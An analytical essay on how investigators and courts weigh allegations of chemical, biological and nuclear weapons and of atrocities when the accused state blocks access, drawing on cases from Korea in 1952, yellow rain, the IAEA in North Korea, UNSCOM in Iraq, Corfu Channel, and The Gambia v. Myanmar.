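The UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar was convinced that entering the country would not necessarily have given it more reliable information, because people who talk to UN investigators there risk reprisals. That is plausible for victims' testimony, but much less so for evidence from graves, barracks logbooks and serving officers, which refugees could not bring with them. But the evidence in Myanmar was disappearing anyway, as bulldozers flattened the burnt villages.

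The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a permanent UN body, took over the mission's material and now prepares files for prosecutors, according to UN News' *‘Increasingly brazen’ war crimes evident in Myanmar, reports Independent Mechanism*. In September 2025, the mechanism reported that the authorities had systematically destroyed Rohingya villages, mosques, cemeteries and farmland. It based this finding on witnesses, satellite images, video and official records, according to Reuters' *Myanmar army razed Rohingya villages to build security outposts, UN-backed report says* (2025). The finding supports the mission's account but is not fully independent of it, because the mechanism inherited the mission's evidence.

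Myanmar has since complained about how the UN gathers evidence from a distance. In *Observations on the Report of the High Commissioner for Human Rights*, a reply to a later UN report, Myanmar's Permanent Mission in Geneva accuses the UN of relying on "unreliable sources". It also says that Myanmar had no time to provide information about an alleged incident at a camp for displaced people in September 2024.

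### Germ warfare charges in Korea, 1952

The Myanmar mission gathered its own evidence. Other bodies have relied on what the accuser gave them, and an accuser has reasons to select evidence that supports its case or to invent it.

In early 1952, during the Korean War, North Korea and China alleged that American aircraft were dropping infected insects and other germ-carrying objects on their territory. Leitenberg (2008), in *False Allegations of U.S. Biological Weapons Use during the Korean War*, describes how the two governments then refused every investigation they did not control. The Red Cross applied four times and gave up at the end of April. The World Health Organization (WHO) offered help with epidemics, without success, and in 1953 the UN General Assembly set up a five-country commission that never began work. China said that the Red Cross and the WHO only wanted intelligence on how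 well the weapons had worked. Iran's deputy foreign minister made much the same argument in 2026 to keep inspectors away from bombed nuclear sites.

The two governments instead wanted scientists invited through the World Peace Council, a Soviet front organisation. The International Scientific Commission (1952) had six members, from Sweden, France, Britain, Italy, Brazil and the Soviet Union. The best known was Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biochemist who spoke Chinese and had worked in China during the Second World War. A Chinese physicist joined them as liaison and could take part in their discussions but not vote. Most of a Chinese reception committee also travelled with them.

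#### What the commission saw

The commission worked in China and North Korea from late June to the end of August 1952. Its members spent whole days in laboratories where Chinese and Korean scientists demonstrated their results, and travelled to a district where plague-infected voles had supposedly fallen from the sky. Leitenberg therefore slightly overstates the case when he says the commission did no field investigation, but the hosts had collected the crucial specimens before the commission arrived. In *The Courage of Galileo*, a study based on Needham's papers, Buchanan (2001) found that the hosts did not let the commission visit the site of any new alleged attack.

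The International Scientific Commission questioned about 200 scientists and 400 other people, including captured American airmen who had confessed to dropping germs. Joseph Needham, one of its members, said afterwards that he had not asked to see the airmen alone because he did not want to hurt their captors' feelings. After the war many of the airmen withdrew their confessions, but under threat of court martial, so they were not free to say what they liked either time.

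The commission recognised that germ warfare is very hard to prove. It wrote that the ideal evidence would be an aircraft forced down with its cargo intact and a crew ready to confess. Failing that, it looked for incidents that fitted a pattern: witnesses saw a plane, people then found insects or animals in an odd place or season, a laboratory grew dangerous bacteria from them, and cases of disease followed. This reasoning is legitimate when the parts of the pattern come from different sources, but in 1952 nearly all of them came through the same two governments.

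The members checked some details and found translation errors and withdrawn identifications in the earlier Chinese and Korean documents. They also failed to confirm an early claim that some of the insects belonged to genera unknown in the region. But they gave great weight to a list of 18 species of insects and spiders, 12 of which had appeared an average of nine weeks earlier in the year than usual. According to Leitenberg, three Canadian scientists suggested another explanation, that a massive and probably unprecedented effort to collect insects was bound to produce some novelties.

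The commission judged the testimony "too simple, too concordant, and too independent" to doubt, but a well-organised host would also produce concordant testimony. When someone asked Needham what proof he had that the plague bacteria came from the voles, he reportedly replied, "None. We accepted the word of the Chinese scientists."

#### The Soviet documents and the defence of the charge

In January 1998 a Japanese newspaper, *Sankei Shimbun*, published excerpts from a dozen Soviet documents on the allegations of American germ warfare in Korea. *Deceiving the Deceivers* (Weathersby, 1998) translated them into English. In April 1953, three Soviet officials who had served in North Korea stated that the North Koreans, with Soviet help, had faked contaminated areas for the visiting delegations and obtained plague and cholera bacteria. One of the officials, Glukhov, said explosions had been set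 off near the visiting scientists to frighten them away. The following month, the Soviet government called the accusations "fictitious" in a message for Mao Zedong and recommended dropping them.

These documents also have a custody problem. Someone copied them by hand in the Russian Presidential Archive and later typed them up, and researchers have seen neither the originals nor photocopies. The three statements were addressed to Lavrenti Beria, the security chief, who was then building a case against a rival. Weathersby points out that Soviet security services routinely extracted false testimony. The statements also do not fully agree. The former ambassador, Razuvaev, wrote that mines in the area the scientists visited had not exploded.

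Weathersby still thinks the documents are genuine, because their contents are intricate and agree with many other sources. She also cites Russian Foreign Ministry files, available through normal research procedures, that show Soviet officials in 1952 working out how North Korea could refuse the Red Cross and the World Health Organization. Moscow and its allies did drop the campaign in the spring of 1953.

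Defenders of the charge attack the documents' origins. *On the Biological Warfare "Hoax" Thesis* calls them a dossier "allegedly smuggled" out of the archive. In a 1998 book that Buchanan discusses, the historians Stephen Endicott and Edward Hagerman made a more positive case for the charge. They showed that the United States was developing germ weapons at the time, with expertise it had secretly acquired from Japan's wartime programme, and that China had mounted an enormous public health campaign in 1952. They acknowledged finding no clear direct evidence of American use in the US archives open to them.

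American interest in germ weapons makes the accusation less absurd than Western governments claimed in 1952, but it is weak evidence that anyone used them. China's health campaign is even weaker evidence of an attack, because frightened officials would have organised the same campaign whether or not one had happened. Weathersby thinks Chinese commanders in the field sincerely suspected an attack, and that Mao carried on with the charge after learning they were wrong. One of the few later physical tests also went against the charge. Leitenberg reports that in 2002 scientists in the United States analysed about 200 anthrax samples from Chinese collections, including some that China had attributed to American attacks, and found only native Chinese strains.

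The charge is almost certainly false. Even readers who reject all the Soviet documents have little reason to believe the charge based on the commission's evidence, because the commission could not tell a real attack from a staged or imagined one.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused Soviet-backed forces of attacking people in Laos and Cambodia with toxins (Meselson and Robinson, *The Yellow Rain Affair*, 2008). The alleged victims were Hmong resistance fighters and villagers in Laos, and Khmer Rouge soldiers and villagers in Cambodia. Refugees had described a sticky yellow liquid falling from aircraft, followed by dizziness, bloody vomiting and sometimes death. Tests for the usual chemical weapons found nothing, but a laboratory in Minnesota then reported trichothecenes, poisons made by moulds, on a leaf and stem from Cambodia.

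A UN expert group investigating the allegations could not enter Laos or Cambodia and had to work from Thailand. Its final conclusion, reproduced in a cable from the US Mission to the UN, was that the experts "could not state that these allegations had been proven" but could not disregard circumstantial evidence that someone might have used some sort of toxic chemical in some instances. They did not name a substance or a culprit.

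Scientists outside the UN offered a different explanation, that the yellow spots were bee droppings. Ashton, Meselson and colleagues (1983) compared spots from an alleged attack in Thailand with bee droppings from Massachusetts and found them very similar, down to the pollen inside. According to the magazine Distillations, the pollen grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them, and the leaves carried little more toxin than plants elsewhere in South-East Asia. This evidence counted against American officials' earlier suggestion that the attackers had used pollen to carry the toxin.

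Honeybees defecate in flight, sometimes in large numbers, and rarely foul their nests. In March 1984 a shower of droppings hit Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, and Thomas Seeley, a bee specialist, in a Thai forest. It lasted five minutes and left about 200 spots per square metre, according to a press report, *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*. The bibliography in the Meselson Archive's *Yellow Rain* lists a pollen study of "yellow rains" in Jiangsu province that Chinese scientists published in 1977, four years before Haig's speech.

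The United States has not retracted the charge, and many of its documents on the affair remain classified, according to the encyclopaedia article *Yellow rain*. Critics of the bee explanation point out that the laboratories reported no false positives on the harmless control samples the government sent them. They also cite tests from 1982 in which 24 of 73 alleged victims had the toxins in their bodies. How strongly those results support the charge depends on how many people nearby who reported no attack would also have tested positive.

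Supporters also used circumstantial evidence from other wars. The US Congressional Research Service (1983) noted that Soviet troops in Afghanistan had gas masks and decontamination equipment. Troops would also carry this equipment if they only feared a chemical attack.

Bees explain the spots, which were nearly all the physical evidence for toxin warfare. The illnesses and deaths that refugees described must have had another cause, which could have been disease, hunger, conventional weapons or possibly some other chemical. The UN group's vaguer suspicion is therefore still neither proved nor refuted.

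### Independent sources and independent custody

The Myanmar mission and the 1952 commission both questioned hundreds of people, so the number of witnesses cannot explain why one is more believable than the other. Suppose each witness has a one-in-ten chance of reporting an attack that never happened. The chance that five independent witnesses would all report it is one in 100,000. If there is also a one-in-twenty chance that a host has coached the whole group to report it, the chance of five matching false reports rises to about one in twenty, and interviewing 500 people instead of five barely reduces it.

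A reader can judge a finding by how many separate sources it has and whether the investigators or one of the parties chose them. The finding that villages in Rakhine were burned had at least two sources, satellite images and refugees whom the mission had selected. The reliability of a sample also depends on when someone independent of both sides took charge of it. A party to the conflict or an unknown villager had handled the 1952 insects and many of the yellow rain leaves before the chain of custody began, and careful laboratory work afterwards could not make up for that.

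Investigators who are shut out can still collect material elsewhere for comparison. An unusual finding at the site of an alleged attack means little until someone has looked just as hard for it where nobody claims there was an attack. Leitenberg argues that in 1952 an international panel should have compiled disease records for the region and sampled insects in South Korea, where no one would have stopped it. The bee researchers did something similar with droppings from Massachusetts.

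## Checking the accused's own declaration

A declaration gives investigators specific figures to test. Inspectors can check the amounts of a material that a government says it made, bought and used against each other, suppliers' invoices and samples from the government's own sites. This is largely how they exposed false declarations by North Korea in 1992 and Iraq in 1995, and both governments had supplied much of the evidence themselves. But in 2003 the United States and Britain used the same kind of arithmetic to help justify a war over weapons that Iraq no longer had.

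### Material balance

To calculate a material balance, inspectors add up everything a state made or imported, then subtract what it used, destroyed or still holds. Anything left over is unexplained. The method suits things that people can weigh or count at a few points of supply, such as plutonium, the ingredients of nerve agents or perhaps AI chips.

Suppose a state has imported 100 tonnes of a chemical that it could turn into nerve agent:

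| | Tonnes | Typical error (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Imported, from suppliers' invoices | 100 | 1 |
| Used, from factory logs | 60 | 3 |
| Destroyed, estimated from the size of a burial pit | 25 | 5 |
| Still in store, weighed by inspectors | 10 | 0.1 |
| Unexplained | 5 | about 6 |

The five-tonne shortfall is smaller than the combined error of about six tonnes. Independent errors partly cancel out, so inspectors combine them by squaring each one, adding the squares and taking the square root. With a combined error of that size, an honest state would appear at least five tonnes short about one time in five.

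Lost records have a similar effect. If a fire destroys the logs for eight of the 60 tonnes used, the unexplained amount rises from five tonnes to 13, although none of the chemical has moved.

Errors also grow with the size of the programme. By 1994 Iraq had declared 17,657 tonnes of imported ingredients for chemical weapons, according to the chronology CBW Events. A 1 per cent error in that figure would be about 177 tonnes.

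### North Korea, 1992–1993

North Korea's first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, covered only about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for even a crude bomb (Albright 1994, *North Korean Plutonium Production*). North Korea said it had extracted the plutonium in a single operation in 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods out of its small reactor at Yongbyon. It also admitted that an experiment in the 1970s had yielded a few grams.

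Inspectors took samples of the plutonium, of the waste left over from extracting it, and of residue inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians handle it. They dated the residue by measuring its americium, which forms as plutonium-241 decays at a known rate. Purifying plutonium removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago someone purified the plutonium. The results pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

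The waste and the plutonium did not match either. Fuel that spends longer in a reactor builds up more plutonium-240, so plutonium and waste from the same rods should contain it in the same proportion, but these did not. In a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, who then headed the agency, compared them to two gloves from different pairs. The mismatch suggested that the matching waste and plutonium existed somewhere but had not been declared.

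#### Grams or kilograms

The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing, because the composition of a waste sample does not depend on the size of the tank it came from. IAEA inspectors considered two possibilities. North Korea might have processed more fuel from an older research reactor than it admitted, which they thought would yield a few tens of grams at most. Or it might have taken more rods from the Yongbyon power reactor, which could yield several kilograms.

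Albright calculated that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms of plutonium, enough for one or perhaps two bombs. He warned that such estimates could be too high, because no analyst wanted to be the one who underestimated. Dreicer (2000), in *How Much Plutonium Could Have been Produced in the DPRK IRT Reactor?*, later calculated that the research reactor could realistically have made about four kilograms at most over 31 years, and less than one before the IAEA began monitoring it in 1977.

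North Korea replied that waste from the 1970s experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the agency had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the discrepancies. But it could not explain the glove boxes, which contained plutonium that had been purified in 1989 and 1991 and could not have come from old waste in a tank.

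#### The request for a special inspection

The waste from extracting plutonium offered a way to measure how much plutonium was missing. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix told the Council that extracting each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is far harder to hide.

Satellite photographs from another government showed two places at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores. Workers had covered one with earth and planted trees and shrubs on it. The other was a building that had two storeys in early photographs but appeared to have only one in later ones, because somebody had piled soil around the lower floor. IAEA officials had visited it in September 1992, before they received the photographs, and had seen a one-storey building with some military equipment in it.

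On 9 February 1993 the agency formally requested a special inspection of both places, a step it had never taken before at an undeclared site. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on information from a third party. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency replied that North Korea's own samples had already cast doubt on its declaration, so the agency could not ignore what it knew about the sites. This was a strong answer because North Korea had supplied the plutonium and the waste itself, whereas a hostile government could forge or misread a photograph.

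#### After the refusal

North Korea announced on 12 March 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, just before it was due to take effect, but inspectors gained little. Blix (1993) reported in *Letter dated 16 September 1993 from the Director General* that when a team arrived in August, North Korea was willing to let it change the tapes and batteries in the surveillance equipment and do little else. The team left with only part of its work done.

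In 1994 the agency lost its one other way to reconstruct the past. North Korea maintained that nearly all the fuel in its reactor was the original load from 1986. If that was true, it could not have extracted enough plutonium for a bomb. Inspectors could have tested the claim by measuring a few hundred rods from known positions in the reactor. In May North Korea began unloading the fuel without letting them choose any rods. It offered to let them sample rods later from the storage pond, where they could no longer tell which part of the reactor each rod had come from. The UN Security Council repeated the agency's warning that the chance to test the claim would be gone within days. North Korea was using a fast unloading machine that Western intelligence had not known about, and on 2 June the agency declared that the chance was lost.

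That October the United States and North Korea agreed to freeze the programme. The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon from November 1994 to December 2002 to monitor the freeze, but North Korea did not let them investigate the earlier plutonium. North Korea then expelled them and restarted the reactor in January 2003, according to *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* (Braun, Hecker and colleagues, 2016). Euronews (2026) reported that in April 2026 Rafael Grossi cited an estimate that the country had "a few dozen warheads".

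Those warheads are weak evidence that North Korea was hiding kilograms of plutonium in 1992, because their plutonium could have come from the fuel unloaded in 1994, which contained about 25 kilograms by Albright's estimate, or from the restarted reactor. The samples did show that the declared history was false, but it is still unknown whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The IAEA (2024) reports that it has not been able to carry out all the necessary checks in the country since 1994.

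### Iraq's missing growth medium

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) after the 1991 Gulf War to find and eliminate Iraq's banned weapons. It had much stronger powers than the IAEA had in North Korea. Even so, Iraq insisted for four years that it had never had more than a small military research programme on biological weapons, in which ten people had produced ten papers.

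In April 1995 UNSCOM (1995) told the Security Council why it did not believe this. Much of its case concerned growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. An Iraqi government purchasing office had imported nearly 39 tonnes of it in 1988. Inspectors had found about 22 tonnes still in storage, so about 17 tonnes were missing. (The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* gives 42 tonnes as the total for all imports before 1991.)

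Iraq said it had bought the medium for hospital laboratories and had ordered far too much by mistake. But its own figures showed that its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the 1988 purchase would have lasted almost 200 years, although the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years. Even if the hospitals had used only the missing 17 tonnes from 1988 to the end of 1994, they would have used about 1.4 tonnes of it.

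The type of medium and the packaging were also wrong for hospitals. Medium spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals buy it in packs of a kilogram or less, but this consignment came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. It lacked the types hospitals use most, and the types it included were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin. Meanwhile, the health ministry kept buying small packs through its own import office. It ordered a few kilograms of two types only months after the other office had bought more than two tonnes of the same types.

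Iraq said it had sent the 17 tonnes to hospitals around the country in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. It said none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq had tonnes of the same medium in good condition but had not sent the looted hospitals any replacements. It also presented delivery documents, which it later admitted it had "recreated".

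These details supported UNSCOM's case more strongly than the amount missing did. Incompetence could explain the loss of 17 tonnes of material. But an order for hospitals would almost never consist of large drums of the wrong types, and the government had already relied on fabricated documents to explain the loss.

The same office had also bought a dryer that could turn bacterial slurry into particles of 1 to 10 micrometres, a size that disperses well as a weapon. Iraq denied that the office had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax, but the potential supplier confirmed it. Iraq also said that its plant at Al Hakam had only ever been meant to make animal feed, but the plant's design included expensive air filters of a kind used for work with infectious material.

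UNSCOM reported a "high risk" that Iraq had bought these items, and used some of them, to produce biological agents. It did not claim that Iraq had filled any bombs or that any agent still existed.

### What Iraq admitted before and after the defection

Iraq first admitted to an offensive biological programme on 1 July 1995, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995). It said it had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam but denied putting any of them into weapons. Five weeks later, in August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, left Baghdad and fled to Jordan. Popular accounts often credit him with exposing the biological programme, but these dates do not support that.

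UNSCOM's accounting was only one reason for the admission. Iraq wanted the Council to lift sanctions, and its deputy prime minister had promised to address the biological question if the prospects for that looked good. But by then the hospital story had collapsed, and UNSCOM had received more documents from foreign governments. UNSCOM also suspected that Iraq had adjusted the production figures it submitted that July to account for the missing medium.

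Kamel left on 7 August. Ten days later Iraq withdrew the supposedly full and final declaration it had submitted on 4 August, and admitted it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. On 20 August an Iraqi general directed UNSCOM's chairman to a farm he said had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, UNSCOM's team found boxes holding more than half a million pages of documents, most of them on the nuclear programme. Iraq said Kamel had hidden all this from its leadership.

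UNSCOM had therefore correctly concluded from the growth medium that Iraq had made biological agents, but nobody could have worked out from the medium that Iraq had filled 166 bombs with them.

### False balances and secret destruction

The August revelations also embarrassed UNSCOM by showing that its recent judgements about Iraq's chemical weapons and missiles were wrong. Two months earlier, it had told the Council in its *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995) that it had a good overall picture of Iraq's past chemical weapons and had essentially finished accounting for the missiles.

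Iraq declared that it had destroyed 89 long-range missiles in 1991, but it had destroyed only 83. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had added the other six to hide tests and its efforts to build its own engines. The missile account had appeared to balance because Iraq chose the figure to make it do so. A state that knows what inspectors will add up can do this with any entry they cannot check themselves, and a balanced account is then no evidence of honesty.

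Iraq had also described its work on the nerve agent VX as a failed experiment that produced 260 kilograms at most. After studying the new documents, UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had made VX on an industrial scale.

The VX figures had looked odd even in April. Iraq said it had imported 200 tonnes of one ingredient, di-isopropylamine, and that bombing in the Gulf War had destroyed 213 tonnes of it. The extra 13 tonnes might only reflect careless rounding, but they could also mean Iraq had another source. The documents found in August did show Iraqi efforts to make the chemical domestically.

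Iraq did the most lasting damage to the accounts in the summer of 1991, when it secretly destroyed a large part of its banned weapons and materials instead of handing them all over. It never supplied complete records. It said, for example, that it had disposed of 247 tonnes of another VX ingredient by scattering it on the ground and burying it in pits. Inspectors found the chemical there, and the pits were about the right size, but the inspectors could not measure how much had gone in. Every such case left an amount that inspectors could not verify, and even honest cooperation later might not have resolved it. The OPCW has faced a similar difficulty with parts of Syria's chemical declaration.

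UNSCOM (1996) described the quantities it still could not account for as "relatively minor, but highly significant". Its inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. In its last full accounting, UNSCOM (1999) declined to give any material balance for biological weapons because it had no firm figures for how much Iraq had made or destroyed.

### Iraq, 2002–2003

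By 2002 no inspector had been in Iraq for almost four years, and Western governments turned to the discrepancies UNSCOM had left unresolved. That October, a US intelligence estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Its reasons included those discrepancies and UNSCOM's view that Iraq could have made two to four times as much anthrax and botulinum toxin as it had declared, according to *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, part of a 2004 US Senate report. The estimate also relied on informants such as Curveball, whose stories later proved false.

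Political leaders dropped much of the remaining uncertainty. In January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that Iraq had once had enough material to make over 25,000 litres of anthrax and had given no evidence of destroying the material. The figure was an estimate of what Iraq could have produced, but listeners could easily take it for a stockpile. In March the British prime minister, Tony Blair, read Parliament a list of unaccounted-for weapons and called the idea that Saddam had destroyed them unilaterally "palpably absurd".

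Secretly destroying weapons leaves much the same gap in the accounts as secretly storing them. Suppose someone in 2002 thought Iraq was equally likely to have kept its old weapons or to have destroyed them without proper records. If either course would leave a large gap nine times in ten, then finding a large gap does not change the odds.

In 1995 UNSCOM had to decide whether Iraq had imported growth medium for a weapons programme or had mistakenly ordered it for hospitals. UNSCOM could use the evidence to distinguish the two, because a weapons programme needs tonnes of medium in large drums and hospitals do not. UNSCOM was also investigating Iraq's past activities. In 2003 governments wanted to know what Iraq had at that time, which they could not determine from a calculation based on imports from the 1980s.

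Some of the missing material would have been useless by then. UNSCOM had reported that Iraq's sarin was no more than 60 per cent pure and stayed usable only for short periods, though Iraq had partly avoided this problem by storing the ingredients separately. Anthrax spores and mustard gas last much longer.

#### What the inspectors reported

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002 under UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, with Blix now in charge. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before it withdrew in March 2003, and 88 of those sites were new to UN inspectors. By 7 March, the IAEA had reported 218 inspections at 141 sites and had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

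UNMOVIC found a few empty chemical warheads and some old shells containing mustard gas, but no significant quantities of banned weapons and no sign that Iraq had resumed making them. It also supervised the destruction of missiles that exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres. Its inspectors checked several dozen places that foreign intelligence services had suggested, and Blix said afterwards that only three had yielded anything, none of it chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Those visits were probably the best test of the American and British case, because the governments had chosen the places.

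Blix was more careful than the governments about items Iraq had not accounted for. He told the Security Council in February that nobody should jump to the conclusion that they existed, although he could not rule it out. The quantities in dispute had also shrunk. UNMOVIC listed about 2.2 tonnes of growth medium as unverified, compared with the 17 tonnes missing in 1995. But Blix got some things wrong. In January he had said there were strong indications that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared and had kept some of it after 1991.

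#### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group (2004), an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country, questioned captured officials and scientists, and read government files. It found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991, and that it appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. Iraq had largely carried out the secret destruction that Blair thought absurd.

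The group suspected that the Iraqi government meant to restart its biological programme one day. It was also troubled that Iraq had learned to produce its own growth medium in the 1990s, but it found no direct evidence that anyone had used this medium to grow anthrax.

Even with free access to the whole country, the Iraq Survey Group could not account for all of Iraq's old weapons. For instance, it could not document that Iraq had destroyed all its biological agent, because the people who destroyed it had kept so few records. Some of the missing chemical weapons did still exist, though they hardly amounted to an arsenal. Between 2004 and 2011, American and Iraqi troops came across roughly 5,000 chemical shells, warheads and bombs, all made before 1991 and many badly corroded.

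## What a refusal to cooperate proves

When a government keeps inspectors out, people soon infer that it must have something to hide. Lawyers call this an adverse inference, a conclusion drawn against a party because it did not produce evidence it holds. National courts use it routinely. If a company shreds a contract, a judge may assume that the contract would have helped the other side. International courts have been more careful, and mostly treat a state's control of the evidence as a reason to accept indirect proof against it.

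### Albania's minefield

The rule goes back to *The Corfu Channel Case*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1949. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Albania denied laying the mines or knowing about them, and Britain could not search Albania's military files.

In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice refused to infer that Albania knew about the mines simply because they were in its waters. It held that a state's control of its territory does not shift the burden of proof. Because that control often keeps the injured state from getting direct proof, the court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

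Two groups of facts persuaded the judges. The first was Albania's behaviour. It watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers there in May 1946. When British minesweepers cleared the minefield in November, Albania protested to the UN about the minesweepers but made no complaint about whoever had mined its waters and opened no inquiry.

The court also considered what a lookout could see from the shore. Naval experts it had appointed went to the bay and had a blacked-out motor ship pass an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night. The experts could hear the ship 1,800 metres away and see it at up to about 1,900. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the coast, and laying the whole field would have taken at least two hours.

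The court concluded only that Albania must have known about the mines. Britain also alleged that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance, and produced a former Yugoslav naval officer who said he had seen mines being loaded. The judges found this evidence too uncertain for such a grave charge.

In Corfu Channel, only Britain refused outright to hand over documents. The court asked for the navy's orders for the voyage, which might have shown whether the ships were there to test Albania's reaction, and Britain withheld them as naval secrets. The court relied on what the ships had done and declined to draw any further conclusion from the refusal. The case gives little support to the idea that silence proves guilt, although people often cite it for that. Albania lost because of what its lookouts could see and how its government behaved.

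### Human rights courts

Manfredo Velásquez, a Honduran student, disappeared in Tegucigalpa in September 1981. People who make a prisoner disappear usually destroy the evidence too, so an ordinary burden of proof would reward them for destroying as much as possible. In *Case of Velásquez-Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state cannot defend itself by pointing to a lack of evidence that nobody could obtain without its cooperation. The court added that it could treat a government's silence or evasive answers as an admission, unless the record indicated otherwise. It accepted that a criminal trial would not allow this.

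Even so, the court relied on more than Honduras's silence. Witnesses first established that Honduran officials had carried out or tolerated between 100 and 150 disappearances from 1981 to 1984. Other evidence then connected Velásquez's disappearance to that practice. In a related case in 1989, the court did not hold Honduras responsible because this connection was not proved. Two Costa Ricans, Francisco Fairén Garbi and Yolanda Solís Corrales, had vanished while travelling through Honduras in the same period, but the evidence conflicted on whether they had left the country alive.

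Prisons are the main exception. A state may not know what happened in a remote valley, but it should be able to account for people it has locked up. In 1995 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights placed the burden of proof on Peru in the case of three prisoners who disappeared after the navy crushed a prison riot, because the government had controlled both the prison and the investigation.

The European Court of Human Rights requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, though it accepts inferences that are strong, clear and consistent with one another. Article 38 of the European Convention on Human Rights separately requires states to give the court the help it needs to examine a case. In the case the court decided in 2014 on Russia's mass expulsion of Georgians, Russia had refused to hand over police circulars, calling them state secrets. The court found a breach of Article 38 and presumed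 that Georgia's account of what the circulars ordered was credible. This presumption covered only the contents of the withheld documents.

Russia took no part in the merits stage of *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) at the European Court of Human Rights. The judges worked through a very large body of evidence and applied the usual standard of proof rather than treating Russia's absence as a confession. They also drew inferences from the limits on access for independent monitors. They found Russia responsible for widespread abuses in Ukraine and for shooting down flight MH17 in 2014 with 298 people on board. Russia had also breached Article 38, the duty to cooperate with the Court.

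On MH17, the court found that Russia had refused the international investigators' requests for legal assistance, and that its failure to cooperate had materially affected their inquiry into the role of Russian forces and senior politicians. Russia had also put out inaccurate and fabricated information. Fabrication is usually much stronger evidence of guilt than refusal, because many innocent governments keep secrets and few need to forge anything.

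Treating obstruction as a separate breach also lets the court condemn a state for withholding evidence without claiming to know what the evidence would have shown. The IAEA's board did something similar with Iran in June 2025.

### Srebrenica

The International Court of Justice was much more cautious in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Bosnia wanted the full minutes of Yugoslavia's Supreme Defence Council, which might have shown how far Belgrade directed the Bosnian Serb army. Serbia had blacked out passages on national security grounds. The court decided not to ask for the complete text, because Bosnia already had extensive evidence from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Bosnia suggested that the court could draw its own conclusions from the blacked-out passages, but the court wrote only that it had "not failed to note" the suggestion.

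The judges found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995, but that Serbia was not responsible for their acts. They held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide and failing to help punish it. The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented. He argued that the court should have called for the minutes and that a refusal by Serbia could then have justified shifting the burden of proof or drawing inferences more freely.

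The dissenting judge had the better argument on this point. The majority could reasonably decline to guess at the contents of the redacted passages, especially on a charge of genocide. But it could easily have asked for the unredacted minutes. Serbia might have produced them, and if it had refused, the court could at least have assessed the refusal.

### How courts weigh commission reports

A court must be close to certain before it holds a state responsible for grave crimes, so it cannot simply adopt a conclusion that a commission reached on reasonable grounds. But it can use the observations behind that conclusion, such as what investigators saw in a cellar or what several witnesses told them separately, and combine them with other evidence to meet its own standard.

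In its 2025 judgment, the European court gave "significant weight" to the factual reporting of the UN commission on Ukraine, which had visited the country many times, held hundreds of interviews and inspected graves and places of detention. It approached the commission's legal conclusions "with some caution" and reached its own. A report can evidently carry weight in court even if the investigators never saw the site, since the court also gave substantial weight to the factual reporting of four expert missions sent by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the first of which had not visited Ukraine.

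Commission reports mattered even more in the Rohingya case, because no criminal tribunal had already tried the main facts, as one had for Srebrenica. Adnan's *From Fact-finding To Fact-proving At The ICJ* describes the argument at the hearings in January 2026. The Gambia, which had brought the case, pointed out that the court had earlier relied on a UN report about Srebrenica because it was independent and drew on many sources. Myanmar's lawyers replied that a report gains no weight from its UN status, and that the judges should examine its sources, methods, quality and access. Those tests are sensible, but Myanmar was badly placed to rely on the test of access, since it had kept the UN mission out.

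### The Gambia v. Myanmar

On 19 November 2026 the judges found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. It was the first time the court had held a state responsible for committing genocide. The judgment is final (Human Rights Watch, *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide*, 2026).

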